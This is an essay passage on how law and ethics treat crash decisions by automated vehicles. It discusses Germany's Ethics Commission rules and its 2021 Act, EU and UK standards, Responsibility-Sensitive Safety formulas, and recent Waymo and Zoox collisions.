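A manufacturer can build a vehicle around a well-justified formula and still break the law, because legislators may already have ranked some harms or forbidden some inputs. Germany has the most detailed rules on this. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, made up of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and representatives of industry and the churches. The commission published 20 rules the following June (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The government adopted an action plan to implement them that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Parliament passed the Act on Autonomous Driving in 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first comprehensive national law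 on the subject. Lütge was a member of the commission.

### The commission's rules as a specification

Rule 7 sets a lexicographic order. If an accident is unavoidable, the software must accept damage to animals or property whenever this prevents injury to a person. The commission adds that protecting highly developed animals should take priority over preventing ordinary property damage, but only if injury to people can be ruled out.

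One difficulty the commission saw with this order is that damage to property can itself hurt people, for instance if a car hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill, or cuts off a city's electricity. The commission kept the rule because it works in most cases and current technology can apply it, whereas no car can forecast such indirect harm. The commission didn't discuss how the order deals with small probabilities. Braking hard for a dog nearly always carries some risk of injury to people in the car behind, so a car that followed the order literally would run the dog over. A programmer would need a threshold below which the software ignores a risk of injury, but the rules don't give one.

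Rule 9 covers choices between people. It has four parts:

- The software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce the number of injuries seem to conflict. The commission reconciles them by arguing that when a programmer writes the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. A program that minimises the number of victims could then be in everyone's interest, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", just as a vaccination campaign can be in everyone's interest even if it harms a few people. The commission contrasts this with the case of a hijacked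 plane. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down such a plane to save others.

However, the commission refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. If several people are already in immediate danger, the commission finds it reasonable to demand the option that kills the fewest people, but reports that its members did not reach a consensus. For example, a car with failed brakes that is heading for three people may not swerve into a bystander on the pavement. If the bystander were instead in the road and already in danger, the commission leans towards hitting the bystander rather than the three. To apply this distinction, the software would need a record of who was in danger before it reacted, just as it would for a ban on redirecting harm.

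The equal-measure condition is the closest thing in the rules to a computable test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet switches from braking in its lane by default to minimising injuries. The yearly risk of death falls from 40 to 30 per million for people in cars and from 40 to 38 per million for pedestrians. Both groups are safer, but not equally, so the new program fails the condition as written. It passes if the condition means only that nobody may be made worse off. If the pedestrians' risk had risen to 42, the program would fail on both readings. A regulator could run this check on simulated crashes once someone had decided which reading applies.

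The commission gives no instruction for what it calls genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. It holds in rule 8 that nobody can program these decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and courts decide culpability afterwards from the circumstances. In the commission's example, a car is on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff at the side. A human driver can choose to risk his own life, but a programmer who decides in advance takes that choice away from him.

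The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* sums up Lütge's position as "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The wish is understandable, but a programmer who writes nothing about the hillside still determines what the car will do there. The other rules do not settle the case either. According to the commission, passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves but must not sacrifice people who are not involved in the risks of traffic, and it is unclear whether children playing on a road count as involved.

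### What the German Act adopted

The Act inserted a section 1e into the Road Traffic Act. Every vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
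3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The legislature left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it also did not require vehicles to save the larger number of people. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act follows the constitutional court in refusing to offset lives, but they want a clear statement from the public sector so that companies do not have to decide. They also point out that the Act does not define "personal characteristics". This leaves it uncertain whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing legally. Jaywalking is something a person does, unlike age or body size, so the more natural reading is that the clause does not cover it.

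A decree of June 2022 added a rule for cases where a car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside. The car must not give those people less protection than its occupants. This rules out the passenger-first policy that a Mercedes-Benz manager defended in 2016, but it does not prohibit putting people outside the car first.

These provisions leave most of the moral choice open. In the earlier three-manoeuvre example, the utilitarian rule, maximin and a ban on redirecting harm can each endanger a different person. None of these rules weighs personal characteristics or automatically puts the passenger first, so the wording of the Act and the decree apparently allows a manufacturer to choose any of them.

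The ban on using personal characteristics is also technically complicated because it applies only once an accident is unavoidable. Before that point, the car should slow down near children, as a careful driver would, so an engineer can't comply by deleting age from the system's inputs. The software has to use age in ordinary driving and disregard it when an accident is unavoidable. This rule is easy to write but hard to verify in a neural network that controls the car in both situations.

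### Where the law and the surveys disagree

The table compares the German texts with the survey results from earlier sections.

| Choice | Survey answers | Commission's rules | Act and decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or animal | Spare the person | Person first | Human life first |
| Young or old | Spare the young if forced to choose, mostly treat equally if allowed to | No distinction | No distinction |
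| Larger or smaller group | Spare the larger | No offsetting, though general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Not settled |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Usually spare those crossing legally, depending on the wording | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Passenger or pedestrian | Close to evenly divided | Do not sacrifice the uninvolved | Do not protect people outside less than passengers |

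The best-known conflict between regulation and public opinion is over age, because Moral Machine users strongly preferred to spare the young. But most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat people equally when given that option, so a regulator who forbids weighing lives by age is probably closer to public opinion than the Moral Machine results suggest.

The conflict over whether numbers should count is harder to dismiss. People preferred to spare the larger group however researchers asked the question, but the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another rests on a view of human dignity that majority preference cannot simply override. The two might still be reconcilable, because most respondents were choosing between groups that were both in the car's possible path, which is close to the case the commission left unresolved.

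Under rule 18, the commission would allow self-learning systems, including vehicles trained on survey answers, only if they do not undermine its other rules. A reward fitted to the full Moral Machine data would fail that condition, however accurately it predicted people's choices, because it would teach a car to favour the young.

### Standards outside Germany

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain both German prohibitions, so software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or rank people outside the vehicle below those inside. Two years earlier, an expert group advising the European Commission had published 20 recommendations. The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It would accept that behaviour if the behaviour followed from how the car distributes risk in all its driving, and if this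 distribution made roads safer and reduced inequalities between types of road user. The Munich planner is an attempt to implement these recommendations in software.

Other rules set a level of performance and do not rank harms. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". United Nations Regulation No. 157 prohibits automated lane-keeping systems from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It also requires them to avoid a collision if they can do so safely without causing another.

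A regulator can test such standards more easily than a duty to respect human dignity, but they offer little help in choosing between victims. In Samuel's study, drivers under time pressure were divided between the utilitarian choice and doing nothing, so careful and competent drivers may not share an answer that a machine could match.

### Whether a well-designed car ever faces the choice

Some people in the industry consider the question misconceived. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who used to work for the American robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent an accident.

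This claim is partly right, because a car that keeps its distance and slows down where it cannot see will meet far fewer emergencies. In the simulation by de Moura and colleagues, planning one more step ahead removed a crash that had looked unavoidable. But the claim fails when someone else creates the danger. In Goodall's example, the truck would hit the car at the red light even if the car were perfectly designed.

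That example also shows why an unavoidable collision need not involve a dilemma. The boxed-in car has no alternative, so no rule could change who gets hurt. Choices between victims must be much rarer than collisions, but engineers and regulators might see them differently, as a rough calculation suggests. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one road death in a hundred followed from a choice between victims. At the human death rate, a fleet of that size would be involved in about one such death per century. The whole country would have nearly 400 a year, and about 40 even if automation prevented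 nine road deaths in ten.

The political scientist Heather Roff sets trolley cases aside for a different reason, which is that no single moment in an automated vehicle's decision-making would correspond to pulling the switch. In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Roff expects these vehicles to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the car never has direct access to the true state of the road. It keeps a set of probabilities over possible states, called a belief, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards at a discount. After each action it observes the result, updates its belief and chooses again.

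Roff adds that a learning system would have to train on dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times, and that somebody would first have to specify the right answer. She concludes that people should question the engineers who choose a vehicle's objective and the values it trades off. This is a good argument against treating the dilemma as a separate module, but the moral problem remains because the reward must still assign numbers to hitting a cyclist and hitting a wall. Those numbers determine what the car does when no better action is available given the car's belief.

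Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who works with Ford, answers the industry much as Hübner and White do. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he accepts that manufacturers are not programming trolley problems. But he says that a car facing an unavoidable collision "would nevertheless behave in some way", whether or not anyone designed that behaviour, and that it is fair to ask what the car would do.

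### Safe distances and duties in traffic law

Gerdes had in mind an approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines safe distances around the car, chosen so that nobody would collide if everyone kept to the rules. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

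or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst: the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it reacts and then brakes only at $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$, $b_r=4$ and $b_f=8$ m/s². The minimum distance is about 40 metres. If the designer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the minimum distance falls to 32 metres. The shorter distance lets traffic flow better but puts people at risk whenever a driver ahead brakes harder than assumed. So the formula is computable and consistent, but choosing its parameters still means deciding how much danger is acceptable.

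The approach also includes rules to be cautious where visibility is limited and to avoid an accident if the car can do so without causing another. It has no rule for choosing whom to hit when every path leads to a collision.

Gerdes, who had proposed a lexicographic order with Thornton in 2015, now wants to fill that gap from traffic law, including court decisions and instructions to juries. His proposal starts from a duty of care that the car owes to every road user:

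1. The car follows traffic law unless it has to break it to avoid a collision.
2. It may break the law for that purpose only if it still respects its duty of care to everyone else. It can cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if no traffic is coming the other way.
3. If another road user violates their duty to the car, the car does everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but does not bring anyone else into the conflict.

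A car that detects a cyclist in its lane therefore brakes as hard as possible and does not swerve into an oncoming car, even if hitting that car would probably do less harm. Gerdes argues that people who obey the rules are entitled to travel safely, and that no car can predict the result of a collision well enough to justify swerving. He also expects that a manufacturer would face significant liability if its car killed one person to save five.

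A rule that keeps the car on the course traffic law prescribes is a version of the ban on redirecting harm, with a less arbitrary default course. Traffic law already determines which lane the car may occupy and who has the right of way, and road users know roughly what the law requires of them, so the rule is easier to justify to a stranger than a weight in a cost function.

It is still as strict as the ban, though. If braking in the lane leaves the cyclist with an expected harm of 0.40, and swerving would expose the oncoming driver to 0.01, the car still brakes and hits the cyclist. Most of Krügel and Uhl's participants would probably object. It is also unclear whether the car may scrape an empty parked car to save the cyclist, as Germany's rule 7 would require. Gerdes names falling trees and sinkholes as causes of the collisions that remain, but his principle of resolving the conflict with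 the person who created it does not apply to them, because nobody has violated a duty.

### When is a collision unavoidable?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing a minor injury. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted in Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the child ran across the street from behind a parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo wrote that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

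Waymo compares its cars with a model of a driver who is non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict (NIEON). The model estimates how such a driver would have reacted once the danger became visible. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects that this leaves out what the driver should have been doing before then. A careful driver outside a school expects children to appear from behind parked cars and slows down in advance.

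An invented calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead, and a driver travelling at speed $v$ reacts after $\rho$ seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car does not stop in time and the driver reacts before reaching the child, the speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{hit}}=\sqrt{v^2-2\times 7\times(8-v\rho)}$$

| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Speed at impact |
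|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 11 m/s | 1.0 s | 11 m/s |
| Automated car | 11 m/s | 0.2 s | 6.3 m/s |
| Cautious human | 6 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.8 m/s |
| Cautious automated car | 6 m/s | 0.2 s | Stops in time |

At the same speed, the automated car's faster reaction makes the collision much less severe, as Waymo argues. But a human driver who had slowed down would have hit the child even more gently, and an automated car that had slowed down would have avoided the child. The collision became unavoidable when the child appeared, and only because the car was travelling at the higher speed.

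How fast a cautious driver would have gone in Santa Monica is a question of fact. Koopman concedes that outsiders do not know whether the Waymo had adapted to the scene. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school and the children nearby.

Koopman applies the same reasoning to a collision six days earlier. A robotaxi from Zoox, another American company, hit a car door that a driver had just opened. Zoox said that "contact was unavoidable". A careful driver who noticed someone in a newly parked car might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

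*Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a collision in London on 27 June 2026 between an oncoming motorbike and a Waymo that was trying to turn right out of a queue. An investigator would have to examine the car's decision to turn as well as any options it had in the last second.

Defant thinks robotaxis should be compared with human drivers as they are, including those who text, speed and drive drunk. That comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether robotaxis save lives overall, but it is little help in judging whether a particular car drove carefully enough past a particular school. A fleet could be safer than the average driver and still handle school traffic badly. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after they had illegally passed stopped school buses. Hatlestad, who campaigns for public transport,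 also reports that California barred the company from its freeways in November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. These failures undermine the assumption that cars on the road will always avoid trouble, although they are not dilemmas.

Engineers therefore need an objective that counts people the car cannot see. A planner that adds up harm only to people it has detected gives no weight to a child hidden behind an SUV. If the planner assigns even a small probability to someone stepping out, and the harm increases with speed, it favors driving slowly past the school without any special rule for emergencies.

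### What developers have disclosed

Companies have said little about what their vehicles prioritize. Jalopnik's *We Still Haven't Figured Out How Self-Driving Cars Should Make Life-Or-Death Decisions* reports what Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal* about animals. For large animals such as moose and deer, which can kill a car's occupants, the company prioritizes reducing the potential for injury to people. For small ones such as chipmunks and birds, its software accounts for the danger of braking or swerving.

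Both policies fit the German ranking of people above animals. They also suggest that Waymo weighs the risk of the manoeuvre rather than simply applying a ranking. Jalopnik asks about foxes, porcupines and pets, where a threshold would matter most, but Waymo's answer does not cover them.

Far less is known about choices between people. Waymo's public statements about these collisions do not show whether its software assigns an explicit penalty to injuring a pedestrian, how that penalty compares with the one for injuring a passenger, or whether the car would swerve towards one person to avoid three. Gerdes says that manufacturers have generally rejected the utilitarian solution, and that Ford was using his work to develop requirements for automated vehicles. Neither statement establishes what any car on the road does, so nobody outside the companies can say which of the moral theories, if any,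 a deployed vehicle follows.

Unavoidable accidents are too rare for outsiders to infer priorities from the vehicles' behaviour, and companies keep much of their data private. According to Hatlestad, Waymo has redacted information about where and how long its cars stop from the reports it must file in California.

German law offers a more promising route. Kriebitz and colleagues explain that the federal motor transport authority can request data from autonomous vehicles, including their speed, the conditions around them and alternative driving manoeuvres. If those records include the paths that the software rejected and the harm it predicted for each, an investigator could work out which trade-offs the car had made. For example, if a car repeatedly accepted a small risk to cyclists to avoid a slightly longer delay, an investigator could identify its priorities from ordinary traffic, long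 before it faced an unavoidable accident.
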